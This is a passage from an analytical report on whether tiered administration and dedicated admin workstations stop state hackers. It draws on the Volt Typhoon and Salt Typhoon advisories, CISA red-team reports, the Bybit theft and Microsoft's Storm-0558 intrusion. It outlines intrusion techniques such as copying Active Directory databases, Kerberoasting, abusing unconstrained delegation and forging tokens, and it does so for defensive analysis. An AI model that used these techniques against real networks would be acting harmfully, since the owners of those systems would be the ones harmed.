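Joyce's list of defenses, as Zetter reports it, includes limiting privileges on important systems, dividing up the network and allowing only approved programs to run, but it doesn't mention tiers or dedicated workstations. The trade publication eWeek adds that he wanted organizations to require specific methods of reaching their resources and to watch for unusual use of logins. The defense he called a nightmare was a device that records network traffic independently of the machines under attack, together with an administrator who reads the logs. *NSA Top Hacker* (Hackett, 2016) reports that he also advised defenders to assume an intruder is already inside, and tiered administration starts from the same assumption.

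There are reasons to discount the talk. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in eWeek, thought the NSA believed itself too sophisticated for this advice to slow it down much. Joyce also left out some of his unit's best techniques, including one that inserts malicious code into a target's ordinary web traffic. A workstation that cannot browse the open web would be much less exposed to that technique, but because of such omissions, his list doesn't show what would have stopped his unit. His account of its methods is more believable than his ranking of defenses, because investigators have since found other states' hackers using the same methods.

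### Volt Typhoon

In February 2024, US agencies and their partners in four other countries described a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon. It had broken into communications, energy, transportation and water organizations in the United States and its territories. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical infrastructure in a crisis, which is a different aim from ordinary espionage. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* sets out the usual course of an intrusion:

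1. The group exploits a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall or VPN appliance.
2. It obtains an administrator's login, often by exploiting a further flaw. Sometimes it finds the login stored on the device.
3. It uses that login to reach a domain controller by Remote Desktop.
4. It copies the Active Directory database, which holds the name, group memberships and hashed password of every account in the domain.
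5. It cracks the hashes on its own computers and returns with working passwords.

Windows locks the database while a domain controller is running. To get around the lock, the group uses a built-in Windows tool to take a snapshot of the disk, then copies the database from the snapshot. The snapshot also contains the key needed to decrypt it. Because the group relies on Windows' own tools and real accounts, security software has little malware to find.

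The group kept its access to some networks for at least five years, much longer than the nearly 400 days the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed. It probably copied the database from three domain controllers at one victim over four years, and it copied another victim's database twice in nine months. Copying the database again gave it current passwords after people had changed the old ones. Apart from this, it did little in these networks except explore them.

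The clearest breach of the tier rule involved an unpatched Fortinet firewall. The group probably broke into it through a known flaw and found a domain administrator's account stored there. Under complete tiering, no one would have put a tier 0 login on a device exposed to the internet. If the domain controller had accepted that account only from approved workstations, the stolen password would have been little use. The controls in this case are therefore graded absent or partial. For many of the other victims the grade is unknown, because the agencies describe the intruders' steps in much more detail than the victims' defenses. They note that some victims were small organizations with limited security staff.

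A dedicated workstation would have mattered in another case. The intruders connected by Remote Desktop to a network administrator's computer and tried to copy the Chrome browsing history. The first attempt failed, but they soon opened a compressed file there that presumably held the history. About four months later they came back for the browser's saved passwords and the key that decrypts them. A computer that wasn't used for general web browsing would have held no such history, and probably few saved passwords. If the workstation had been in the administrator's own tier, a login stolen from a lower tier wouldn't have worked on it.

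The agencies' account also makes it possible to estimate what the group would have done next, because it used different methods against different victims.

| Route the group used | Effect of the complete controls | Other route open to the group |
|---|---|---|
| A domain administrator's login stored on a firewall | Removed, because the login would not be there and would not work from an unapproved machine | Exploit a flaw in a tier 0 system, possibly one that only the group knows |
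| Passwords saved in an administrator's browser | Mostly removed by a workstation without general browsing | Break into the personal email accounts of IT staff, which the group also targeted |
| Industrial systems' passwords taken from the domain database | Removed if the intruder never controls a domain controller | Try the manufacturers' default passwords, as the group did on some systems |

These alternatives differ in difficulty. Attacking a hardened domain controller through an unknown flaw is harder than logging on with a stolen password, and it may leave more unusual traces. Trying a default password takes almost no effort, and tiering does not prevent it. Since the group wanted control of pumps and power equipment, a utility with perfect tiering could still have suffered the same harm if its industrial systems used default passwords.

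At one water utility, the intruders used an administrator's login to enter through the VPN and begin moving through the network by Remote Desktop. Over nine months they reached a file server, a domain controller and the server that managed the utility's virtual machines, where they found saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. Tiering would have made it much harder to get from the file server to the domain controller. Whether it would also have protected the plants depends on whether the utility had put the server with the saved connections in a high tier and restricted who could administer it.

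Volt Typhoon also adapts to its victims' defenses. In some networks, it may have used stolen accounts only during working hours to avoid setting off alerts. It extracted login records from domain controllers, apparently to learn when and how particular people logged on. On a tiered network, the same records would have shown which workstations the domain administrators used, and the group could then have targeted those machines. They would have been harder to compromise than a firewall with a password stored on it, but the group had years to try.

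The evidence here that tiering helps detect intruders is stronger than the evidence that it stops them. The agencies write that many organizations have no baseline of normal activity, so their defenders can't distinguish an intruder using a real account from an administrator. On a tiered network, a Remote Desktop login to a domain controller from a VPN address would stand out. Defenders would still need to see the alert and have intact logs. The group selectively deleted logs, so the agencies advise storing them in a central system that only authorized users can alter.

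CISA and its partners recommend both controls in the advisory. They call for a tiering model in Active Directory, administrative workstations hardened according to tier, and the use of sensitive accounts' credentials only on hardened computers. They also warn against keeping any account that could give domain administrator access on an internet-facing device. But neither control is among the four urgent actions at the top of the advisory, which are to install updates, adopt phishing-resistant login factors, turn on central logging and plan to replace unsupported equipment. These may come first because a small water utility can begin all four without redesigning its network.

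Adding the controls after a break-in isn't enough. The agencies tell victims to assume that the group controls the whole domain and to reset every password, including that of the krbtgt account. Victims must reset that one twice because the domain keeps the previous password. The account's key protects Kerberos tickets, so until both resets are done, an intruder who has the key can forge administrators' logins.

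### Network equipment

Windows tiering does not cover routers, and a second set of Chinese intrusions went through them. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries described a campaign against telecommunications companies and other organizations that had been running since at least 2021. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) notes that the campaign partly overlaps with the activity that security firms call Salt Typhoon. The FBI said the campaign had reached more than 80 countries, according to ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations*.

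The intruders had considerable success with known flaws in routers and other devices at the edge of a network, and the agencies had not seen them use unknown flaws. This fits Joyce's claim that state teams rarely need unknown flaws. The agencies also say they often can't tell how the intruders first got in, so the list of flaws is incomplete.

In large networks, routers commonly send administrators' names and passwords to a central server to be checked, often through a protocol called TACACS+. Intruders who controlled a router used its own diagnostic tools to record this traffic. A secret stored in the router's settings protects the passwords in transit, but in at least one case the router stored it in an easily reversed form, so the intruders could have decrypted what they recorded. They also redirected routers to login servers they controlled, which may have let them collect passwords as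 administrators typed them.

A dedicated workstation would not have prevented this theft, because even if the administrator's computer is clean, the password still passes through a router that the intruder controls. Remote Desktop logins have a similar problem when they leave reusable secrets on the remote machine. The agencies recommend that administrators log on with public keys, which addresses the password theft more directly because administrators can prove they hold a key without sending it to the router.

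Network engineers have a counterpart to tiering. The agencies advise organizations to put all router administration on a separate management network, which accepts connections only from approved management stations and jump servers and has no route to customers' traffic. One flaw the intruders exploited let outsiders create administrator accounts through a Cisco router's web interface. An attacker on the internet could not have used this flaw if the interface had been reachable only from the management network. The intruders could still have tried flaws in equipment that must face the internet, such as VPN appliances, or entered through a neighboring provider, since they often moved between networks over trusted connections.

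The separation also makes some intrusions easier to detect. Administrators don't normally log on to one router from another, so the agencies suggest defenders look for such logins. In the agencies' case study, the intruders were stopped before they could go further into the network, but the agencies don't credit any particular control.

These intrusions count as cases where Windows tiering was bypassed. A telecommunications company could have kept every domain administrator on a dedicated workstation and still lost its customers' communications, because an intruder can collect the traffic from the routers without using Active Directory. Dedicated workstations might still have made it harder for the intruders to learn whether they had been noticed. NSA and its partners report that the intruders often compromised mail servers or administrators' devices and accounts to find this out. An administrator's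 separate, locked-down computer is harder to watch, although an intruder who can read the company's mail may learn of the investigation anyway.

### A theft attributed to North Korea

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI (2025), in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, attributed the theft to a North Korean operation that it calls TraderTraitor. Several people at Bybit had to approve each transfer from the wallet, using a web page run by another company, Safe. Safe traced the attack to the computer of one of its developers, who had apparently run a malicious software project. The hackers took session tokens for Safe's cloud account from that computer and used them to change the web page's code. The page then showed Bybit's staff an ordinary transfer, but the transaction they approved gave the hackers control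 of the wallet.

A dedicated workstation at Safe would probably have prevented the theft of the tokens. If developers could change the live website only from a locked-down computer, the everyday laptop that ran the malicious project would have held no tokens for the site. But the hackers might then have hidden their changes in code the developer was writing on that laptop and waited for Safe to publish it. To stop that, Safe would have needed a second person to review each release.

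Dedicated workstations at Bybit would have done much less. The people approving transfers needed Safe's page, so it would have been on the list of allowed websites, and a clean computer would have displayed the same false information. Requiring several approvals didn't help either, because everyone relied on the same page. Even if Bybit had fully adopted both controls, the hackers would have bypassed them through a supplier. A separate device that showed the transaction's true content in readable form could have exposed the deception.

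### What governments promise

Government guidance on the two controls is more cautious than the word "stop" suggests. The Active Directory guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners says that its recommendations as a whole can help prevent intrusions, but it makes narrower claims for the tiered model. It says the model makes attacks harder and riskier, and helps organizations identify a compromise, respond much faster and limit the overall impact. Separate advice from the Australian Signals Directorate says that secure administration can "prevent or delay" unauthorized access to critical systems.

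Delaying intruders helps most before they reach a tier zero system such as a domain controller, while defenders still have a chance to avoid a much harder clean-up. Delaying them later helps little. According to the Australian-led guidance, sophisticated intruders may remain inside Active Directory for months or years, and many of their methods of staying there survive an ordinary clean-up. Removing the most determined ones can require resetting every user's password or rebuilding Active Directory itself.

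Tiering also has limits as a way to detect intruders. The same guidance describes Kerberoasting as hard to detect because it produces the same log entries as normal use, and a rule about where administrators log on does not make the attempt stand out. The agencies suggest planting canaries, decoy objects in Active Directory that set off an alarm when an intruder touches them. Defenders need measures like these in addition to tiers to see an intruder who is still using an ordinary account.

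Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) introduced its principles for dedicated workstations in March 2025, in *Privileged access workstations* (2025). The abstract of a talk by NCSC staff, ONE Conference's *Admin Interfaces Under Siege*, opens by warning that advanced attackers still concentrate on privileged systems. The stated aim, however, is to "reduce the impact of common attacks", which doesn't single out state operators. CISA's advice on Volt Typhoon is similarly modest. It recommends tiering to reduce the potential impact of a compromised account, and hardened computers because they can reduce an intruder's opportunities to move through the network.

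Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) applies this reasoning in its policy. It sorts privileged roles into four tiers by the harm a compromise could cause, in line with NCSC guidance, and requires dedicated workstations only for the top two. Those two tiers cover control of the entire organization and of critical data, applications and cloud services. The third tier covers people who administer a single support application or web server, and the fourth covers those who reset passwords. The department expects a compromise in the third tier to affect only specific components, so it does not require dedicated workstations for that tier.

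## Red-team tests of partly separated administration

CISA runs red-team tests on US federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators. Four of its published reports cover five organizations, and the red team took over the Windows domain in all five. Some of these organizations had given certain administrators separate jump hosts or workstations, so the tests show how an intruder gets past incomplete separation. Such public reports are rare, according to *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026), an article in the trade publication CyberScoop.

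CISA doesn't give the size or cost of its teams. A few months' work by one team is probably closer to RAND's OC3 than to OC4, so most state operators could have used the same routes.

### A federal agency in 2023

SILENTSHIELD is a long, unannounced CISA test that simulates a state operator. US law lets CISA run one on a federal agency without the agency's authorization. The 2023 test, at a large civilian agency that CISA doesn't name, lasted about eight months. For the first five months, the team tried to take over the agency's domain and find ways into other networks. It spent the other three working with the defenders.

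The team broke in twice. The first time, it used a known flaw in a web server to enter a part of the network that ran Solaris, an operating system similar to Linux. A security scanner's account regularly logged on to every machine there with a password and administrator rights, so the team captured the password on one machine and used it to gain control of them all. Under the clean source principle, the scanner belonged in the top tier because it could control everything it scanned.

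The team controlled all of the agency's Solaris systems but couldn't get into its Windows systems because it had no Windows logins. After obtaining some in another way, it showed that it could move between the Solaris and Windows systems unnoticed. Separate logins had therefore held back a simulated state operator when the firewalls would not have. CISA thinks a persistent intruder would probably have found a way across, since several Windows service accounts had weak passwords. The Solaris machines also held personal data and some of the agency's most valuable systems, so a spy might not have needed Windows.

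The second break-in began with a phishing email that one employee opened. From that employee's workstation, the team searched the agency's shared folders and found a file of unencrypted passwords that a former employee had left behind. One password belonged to an account with domain administrator rights in the parent domain, which sits above the agency's domain in Active Directory. Another belonged to an account with administrator rights on most of the servers. Nobody had changed either password in more than eight years. The team used these accounts to reach a server that installs software across the network, where it stole the credentials of server administrators who were logged on.

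### The shared jump host

The agency's workstation administrators and server administrators used separate jump hosts, but domain administrators occasionally used the server administrators' host too. The team took over that host with the server administrator's stolen login and waited for a domain administrator to log on. When one did, the team stole the session token, moved to a domain controller and copied the credentials of every account in the domain.

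A tier 0 account had logged on to a tier 1 machine, which is the main thing the tier rule is meant to prevent. The agency had clearly defined roles for server and domain administrators, but CISA criticized it for not keeping the two groups on separate machines. If the host had refused domain administrators' logins, they would have had to use a separate machine, and the red team would have found no token to steal. The access-management case from Microsoft's incident response team depended on the same kind of shared server.

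An occasional exception matters much more against a patient intruder than a hurried one. Suppose a domain administrator logs in to the shared host on any working day with probability *p*. An intruder who controls the host for *n* working days sees at least one such login with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table compares seven working days, about the median time that ransomware intruders went undetected in Mandiant's 2025 cases, with 100 working days, or about five months.

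| How often a domain administrator uses the host | Chance of a login within 7 working days | Chance of a login within 100 working days |
|---|---|---|
| One day in 20 | 30% | 99% |
| One day in 50 | 13% | 87% |
| One day in 100 | 7% | 63% |

The frequencies are invented, and real administrators' habits are less regular than the formula assumes. Still, the same exception would give a ransomware gang roughly a one-in-eight chance and a state operator nearly a nine-in-ten chance. An organization that tolerates a few exceptions may therefore have useful protection against criminals but very little against states.

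A separate jump host for domain administrators might not have protected this agency, because the team already had the password of an account with domain administrator rights in the parent domain. Under complete controls, either the agency would have removed those rights or the domain controllers would have refused the account from any machine outside tier zero. A project limited to human administrators would have missed the account because software used it.

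### What the identity product blocked

The agency also had an identity management product that controlled how accounts logged on and blocked both pass-the-hash and the equivalent technique for Kerberos tickets. CISA acknowledges that this hampered the team. These are the two main ways to reuse credentials copied from a computer's memory, so the product removed much of the danger of a stray administrator login.

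The team got around the product in two ways. Some accounts, including the two from the password file, weren't enrolled in it, so the team could log on with their passwords. For enrolled accounts, the team took over the sessions of people who were already logged on. It got the domain administrator's token from such a session on the jump host, and only keeping the administrator off that machine would have protected the token.

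CISA found that the defenders didn't know the product well. They hadn't thoroughly tested its settings against common ways of misusing logins, and nobody was watching for its alerts. The product's own server was another weak point. The agency's security staff sensibly did most of their investigating in a separate domain, but the red team had compromised the identity server and saw a likely route from it into that domain.

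### Five months without an alarm

After five months, the team told the agency's security operations center, which watches for intruders, about its intrusion. The center did not appear to be investigating the team's activity. Detection software had quarantined several of the team's programs, including the first phishing payload, but staff did not always read its alerts as part of their daily routine. Solaris administrators had noticed something odd and spent weeks looking into it without telling the security center. The team saw them investigating, reinstalled its access under a different name and continued.

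Partial separation did little to help these defenders. The agency had no standard set of administrative tools, so its staff might use any of the available remote-control protocols, which made it hard to tell an administrator's normal work from an intruder's. The most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra restrictions on who could connect or from where, so a connection from an unusual machine broke no rule. Defenders also discussed their investigations through accounts in the compromised domain.

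The agency's domain trusted those of several partner agencies, which let the team extend the attack beyond the agency. The team used Kerberoasting to obtain the password of a service account in one partner's domain. That account lacked useful rights, but the partner's domain trusted that of a second partner agency, where the same attack yielded a highly privileged service account. The team used that account to enter a machine at the second partner. Even an organization that tiers its own administrators perfectly can be exposed to attacks through the service accounts of an organization it trusts.

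By the time CISA published its report in July 2024, the tested agency had removed more than 30% of its service accounts as unnecessary and planned extra monitoring of logins in front of its tier zero systems.

### A mature organization in 2022

CISA (2023) describes an earlier test of a large critical infrastructure organization with sites across the United States. The organization requested the test, which ran for three months in 2022. It asked the team to try to reach two specialized servers, both sensitive business systems.

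CISA considered the organization's security mature, and some of the test results supported that view. The team found no easily exploitable service among more than three million internet addresses. It obtained the scrambled passwords of 610 service accounts but couldn't crack any of them, and it found no useful passwords in shared folders. The organization did better than the federal agency in all three respects.

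The team still took over the organization's domain, because ordinary users had administrator rights on a SharePoint server, which stores shared documents. The team identified those users from Active Directory and phished one of them. The server also had unconstrained delegation turned on, a setting that makes a machine keep a reusable Kerberos ticket for everyone who logs on to it so that it can act on their behalf. The team made a domain controller log on to the server and captured the controller's ticket. It then used the ticket to copy the krbtgt key, which the organization hadn't changed in over a decade. With that key, the team could forge a login for any account.

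A rule about where people log on would not have prevented the last part of this attack, because the account that logged on to a lower-tier machine belonged to the domain controller. The tier model also bars ordinary accounts from controlling servers and places any server that can capture a domain controller's identity in tier zero, and both rules apply here. The organization had 52 recently active machines with the setting that allows this capture, which meant dozens of possible routes to tier zero that a list of administrators would not have revealed.

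The organization had also not finished rolling out smartcards. A significant share of users had no smartcard protection on their accounts, and the team looked for those accounts and used them to move through the domain. The intruders at the federal agency did the same with unenrolled accounts.

### How close the team came to its targets

The target systems had better protection than the rest of the network. They sat on separate networks, and their administrators used workstations with local firewalls. The team already controlled the domain but still needed a way onto those workstations. It used the organization's device-management server, which can install programs and change settings on enrolled computers. The team gave itself administrator rights in the server's database, then used the server to run its program on an administrator's workstation. It took full control of three workstations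 connected to the target systems this way without anyone noticing.

At the first target, an administrator's workstation had an open, authenticated connection to a bastion host. The team planned to use that connection, which would not have required a password or a second factor. It had also found a network diagram listing the cloud addresses the organization trusted, a block of about 65,000 public addresses, and was able to rent one of them from the same cloud provider. This part of the test ended before the team could use the connection.

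At the second target, the team worked out a likely password from a text file and the workstation's command history. The system also required a passcode, which the team didn't have. The team ran out of time before it could try to bypass this requirement.

These two results deserve different weights. The second factor blocked a real attempt, although it is neither tiered administration nor a dedicated workstation. At the other target, the team ran out of time. CISA assessed that the team could have used administrators' open connections to reach any machine available to the people whose workstations it controlled. A state operator with another month would have had a good chance of succeeding at both targets, since an administrator's open session would also have gotten it past the passcode.

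Later in the test, the team tried to attract attention with 13 conspicuous actions. Ten drew no reported reaction, including using a domain administrator's account to run a program on a domain controller from a workstation, and creating a new domain administrator. Both should have stood out at once on a tiered network with working alerts.

CISA advised the organization to treat device-management systems as high-value assets, with extra restrictions and monitoring, because they give control over thousands of machines.

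### Administrators' workstations under general management

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes a test of about three months at another critical infrastructure organization, again at the organization's request. The organization had separate workstations for administering sensitive networks, some of which couldn't be reached from the main internal network. This test comes closer than the other four to testing dedicated workstations, although CISA doesn't say whether administrators also used these machines for email.

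In this test, the red team sent phishing messages to 13 people. One of them ran the team's programs, but a security control that the team had not discovered blocked the programs. The team instead got in through a hidden access program on a web server, probably left over from an outside researcher's earlier security test. From there it reached a shared drive with the personal folders of hundreds of Linux users. The folders contained 61 private keys for logging on to other machines, and two of the keys belonged to accounts with full control of hundreds of servers.

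The same drive held an unprotected certificate for a Windows server with unconstrained delegation, one of 42 such machines that were not domain controllers. The team used it to capture a domain controller's ticket, much as it had in 2022, and had control of the domain about two weeks after breaking in. CISA says that gaining access to Active Directory is "not unusual" in its tests, and that defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly are rare.

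The organization's representatives then named the administrators' workstations as a target. The team reached each of them through the server that managed most of the organization's Windows computers, both ordinary and administrative. This shared management breaks the clean source principle, and the separate hardware gave no protection against an intruder who had reached that server.

The team hoped that an administrator would carry one of these computers to a sensitive network and connect it there. The team kept its access for several weeks but never received a signal from such a network. Either nobody moved the computers, or they could no longer contact the team's servers after the move. CISA doesn't know which, so the result doesn't show whether those networks were isolated.

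The team also found no route to the private network that housed the industrial equipment. But on a logged-in user's ordinary office computer, it found a connection to a monitoring display for that equipment, with the password stored in the user's folder. The team opened the display and went no further because little time remained. Anyone who can read such a display can learn a good deal about the plant, and the user had reached it without a dedicated workstation.

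### Where defenders noticed

The organization's Linux staff performed much better than its Windows staff. After CISA warned them about the web server, they hunted for the team and reduced its access to four machines. They also noticed an intruder using a powerful key on an automation server that could reach six sensitive systems, because the times and durations of use didn't match the key's normal pattern. This is one of the clearest examples in CISA's reports of defenders detecting an intruder through unusual use of an administrator's credentials. However, the intruder was harder to remove because shutting down the server would have interrupted hundreds of systems.

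After that, the two sides agreed that the defenders would stand down and only observe so that the team could continue. Some of the team's later success is therefore little evidence of whether the defenders could have expelled it.

On the Windows side, the defenders missed the captured ticket, the copying of password data and the forged logins. CISA again identified no response when the team used a domain administrator's account to run programs on workstations and domain controllers. Someone had switched off the organization's alert for additions to the domain administrators' group, but it worked once it was turned back on.

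### Two organizations in 2026

In August 2026 CISA published the results of two red-team tests that it had run at the same time with similar methods. Organization A was in the government services sector and Organization B was in the water sector. The red team took over the domains of both organizations and reached sensitive business systems and cloud services in each.

At Organization A, the team found a web application that still had its default passwords and used it to send phishing emails from an internal address. It got onto four workstations. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes how the team then exploited a badly configured template in the organization's certificate service, which let an ordinary user request a certificate in someone else's name. With an administrator's certificate, the team didn't have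 to steal an administrator's login from any machine, so even perfectly secure workstations for domain administrators would not have stopped this step. The organization needed to treat the certificate service as part of tier zero and remove ordinary users' power over it.

Security software at Organization A raised genuine alerts, but they were hard to pick out among thousands of false ones. One genuine alert concerned a management server that the red team was using. The defenders couldn't find out who owned the server, so they dismissed the alert as a false positive. An organization that doesn't know who is responsible for a server that manages other machines is unlikely to have decided which tier it belongs in. The red team was also reading the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion.

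Three employees at Organization B clicked a malicious link, and each click produced only a medium-severity alert. Staff disconnected the three workstations from the network after 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and the red team lost its access. To keep the test going, employees who knew about it ran the red team's program on an ordinary machine. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* reports that the red team took over the domain through this restored access.

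The quick isolation was a success for detection, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that tiers contributed. A state operator could keep trying for a year, and the same staff would have to catch every further attempt, including those that don't begin with an employee's click.

The red team needed few steps to get from the ordinary machine to the domain. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a file on a software-distribution server contained a service account's unencrypted password. The account had inappropriate rights over a domain controller, and these were enough to copy the domain's password data. Complete tiering would have removed those rights or kept the password off a server that ordinary machines could read.

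### The bastion host at the water organization

Organization B had put a bastion host between its office network and its industrial systems. The team found saved Remote Desktop files that pointed to the bastion host and, on a jump server, login details that let the team log on to it. But the bastion host had no outbound internet connection, so the team's program couldn't contact its operators. The defenders noticed the activity and isolated the machine. The team did not enter the industrial systems.

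The restriction on who could log on to the host failed because a password stored on one shared server gave access to another. The lack of an internet connection and the defenders' attention made up for this, though it is unclear which mattered more. An intruder with time could have worked by hand through the login, without a program that connects back to an outside server, but would have had to do so before the defenders acted.

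Both organizations also gave cloud applications more power than they needed. At Organization B, the team used its control of the domain to re-enable a disabled account that owned an application with access to everyone's mail. The team could then read any employee's mailbox from the public internet. Microsoft sells a feature that restricts where such applications can log on from, much as an authentication policy restricts an administrator's account. Neither organization used it, and according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), CISA's red team has never seen an organization that does. A tiering project limited to people's accounts leaves out these applications, although some can read as much as any administrator.

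Paganini reports that CISA now recommends treating software-management servers as tier 0, with the same protection as domain controllers. Its tests support this, because in all five the testers used a server that manages other machines to obtain administrators' logins, reach administrators' workstations or find a stored password.

### The test that nobody has published

None of the five organizations appears to have had a complete deployment. In three of them, CISA found gaps that full tiering would have closed. The reports on the 2026 tests don't describe the organizations' tiers, but in both tests, the testers reached the domain from an ordinary machine or account by using rights that the tier rule forbids.

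The results are therefore evidence about unfinished controls, and they are consistent across the five cases. Separate roles, jump hosts and workstations did not keep a competent team out of the domain when a single shared machine, management server or forgotten account connected the tiers. Partial separation did slow the intruders. The team at the federal agency was delayed because it lacked Windows logins, and the 2022 team ran out of time trying to get past the protection around the target systems.

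It is hard to say how often organizations fully separate administration, because these five aren't a representative sample. Four of them had asked for a test, and CISA publishes few of the tests it runs. Similar gaps also appear outside red-team tests. CISA (2025) and the US Coast Guard searched another organization's network for intruders and found none, but many of the workstations shared local administrator logins, with no restriction on their remote use. An attacker who stole one of these logins could get into all the workstations that shared it.

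A fair test of the complete controls would start where these tests succeeded, giving the testers an ordinary laptop, later a server administrator's login, and months to reach a domain controller. The organization would first have to show that its domain controllers accept tier 0 accounts only from named workstations, and that no lower-tier system manages those workstations. Afterward, reviewers should check the logs to see which logins the domain controllers refused and whether anyone reacted. Even one failed attempt under those conditions would be more informative about the design than five more successful attacks on partly separated administration.

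The grades below apply to the loss of each domain. None of the cases qualifies as held or broken.

| Organization | Separation in place | Gap that led to the domain | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency, tested in 2023 | Separate jump hosts for workstation and server administrators | Domain administrators sometimes used the server administrators' host | Partial |
| Critical infrastructure organization, tested in 2022 | Separate networks for the target systems, firewalls on their administrators' workstations | Ordinary users controlled a server that could capture a domain controller's ticket | Partial |
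| Critical infrastructure organization, report of 2024 | Separate workstations for administering sensitive networks | An unprotected certificate gave control of a similar server | Partial |
| Organization A, report of 2026 | None described | Ordinary users could request an administrator's certificate | Absent or partial |
| Organization B, report of 2026 | Bastion host in front of the industrial network | A readable file held the password of an account with rights over a domain controller | Absent or partial |

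## The intrusions at Microsoft, which had the controls

CISA's red teams never faced a complete deployment. Among the victims of state hackers that say they had both controls, Microsoft is the best documented, and it wrote much of the guidance on them. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) lists the controls on employees who enter its production environment, the isolated systems that run its cloud services. These controls include background checks, dedicated accounts, secure workstations and hardware devices as a second login factor. Employees cannot use email, video calls or the web in that environment.

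Microsoft wrote that description itself and didn't specify when each control began or what share of employees it covered. The description also applies only to production. Employees read email and browse the web on a separate corporate network, where Microsoft also requires secure devices and logins. In 2023, a Chinese group and a Russian group each got into mailboxes that Microsoft hosted. There is no public evidence that either group went through a production workstation.

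### Storm-0558 and the forged logins

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a Chinese espionage group active since about 2000. Security researchers link the group to the 2009 break-in at Google and the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security firm RSA, so it had a long history of targeting login systems. The fullest account of its 2023 intrusion is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and private-sector members.

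Microsoft's identity service signs each session token with a secret key, and its other cloud services check the signature before they let the holder in. Anyone who has the key can sign working tokens for every account it covers, without logging in at all. The intrusion had four steps:

1. Storm-0558 obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts.
2. It used its own software to sign tokens in the names of people whose mail it wanted.
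3. It presented the tokens to Outlook's web mail service, which accepted them for government and business accounts as well as consumer ones.
4. It read and downloaded the mail.

The key should no longer have worked by then, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but the company postponed doing so. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to that process. No system warned anyone that an old key was still valid.

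The key should also have worked only for consumer mail. In 2018, Microsoft began publishing its consumer and enterprise keys in one shared list, to help applications that serve both kinds of customer. The software library it gave developers checked whether a signature was genuine, but not whether the key was the right kind for the account. When the mail system's developers switched to the shared list in 2022, they assumed the library made both checks.

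Together, the key and this error let the group open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Starting in mid-May 2023, the group broke into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets to reduce the chance of detection.

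The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion in mid-June. It was able to because it paid extra for a log of every access to a mailbox, had written its own alert for unusual activity in that log, and knew which applications normally opened its mail. Tiering would not have exposed the group, because no administrator's account logged in anywhere.

Microsoft canceled the key in late June and almost immediately saw the group try phishing and other methods to get back into the same mailboxes. Investigators rarely see how a state operator responds to losing a way in, and this response is a reason to doubt that removing any single one ends an operation.

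### How the key left Microsoft

In September 2023, Microsoft published what it called the most probable route for the theft. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a copy of its memory. The dump should have left out secrets, but a timing bug left the key in. Staff moved the file from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network, and a scan for secrets missed the key. Storm-0558 later got into an engineer's ordinary corporate account, which had access to the debugging environment. Microsoft no longer had logs that would show the theft.

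On March 12, 2024, Microsoft added a correction to the same page, saying it had not found a crash dump that contained the key. The timing bug had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether it contained the key. Microsoft had also written that moving such a file was consistent with its standard process, but now said only that its rules hadn't forbidden this at the time. Its leading hypothesis was still that mistakes let key material out of the signing environment and that the group reached it through an engineer's account.

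The Cyber Safety Review Board put less trust in that hypothesis. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that it had recognized the error soon after publishing, but it left the page uncorrected for months while the Board kept asking about it. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who stole the key during its creation to an adversary with a quantum computer, and was still investigating them nine months after the discovery. Microsoft considered an insider unlikely. The Board concluded that Microsoft doesn't know how or when the group obtained the key.

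The route of the theft was therefore never proved. The evidence that the engineer was compromised is stronger. Microsoft bought the networking company Affirmed Networks in 2020, and it believes Storm-0558 had already taken over an engineer's device there. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login and let the device connect. Between April and August 2021, the group used a captured session token to enter the corporate network as the engineer and look for documents about cloud management and identity systems.

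Microsoft connects this break-in to the key mainly because it is the only other known Storm-0558 intrusion into Microsoft's network. That is weak evidence, because the key had existed since 2016 and Microsoft would have the same records if the group had stolen it in an earlier intrusion that nobody noticed.

| Step | Did the workstation rule apply? | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The group uses an engineer's device to enter the corporate network in 2021 | No, because the rule covered only production | Bypassed |
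| The group obtains the signing key | Unknown, because nobody knows where the key was at the time | Unknown |
| The group signs false tokens | No, because it needed none of Microsoft's computers | Bypassed |
| The group opens the mailboxes | No, because the mail service accepted the tokens without an approved workstation | Bypassed |

If Microsoft's hypothesis is correct, the theft would get a partial grade. A key that can sign logins for other people's accounts is a tier zero secret wherever it is copied. The debugging environment would therefore have become a tier zero system when the file arrived, but engineers used that environment with the same accounts they used for email. The workstation rule controlled how people entered production but not which files left it. That gap would matter equally for stray copies of an AI model's weights.

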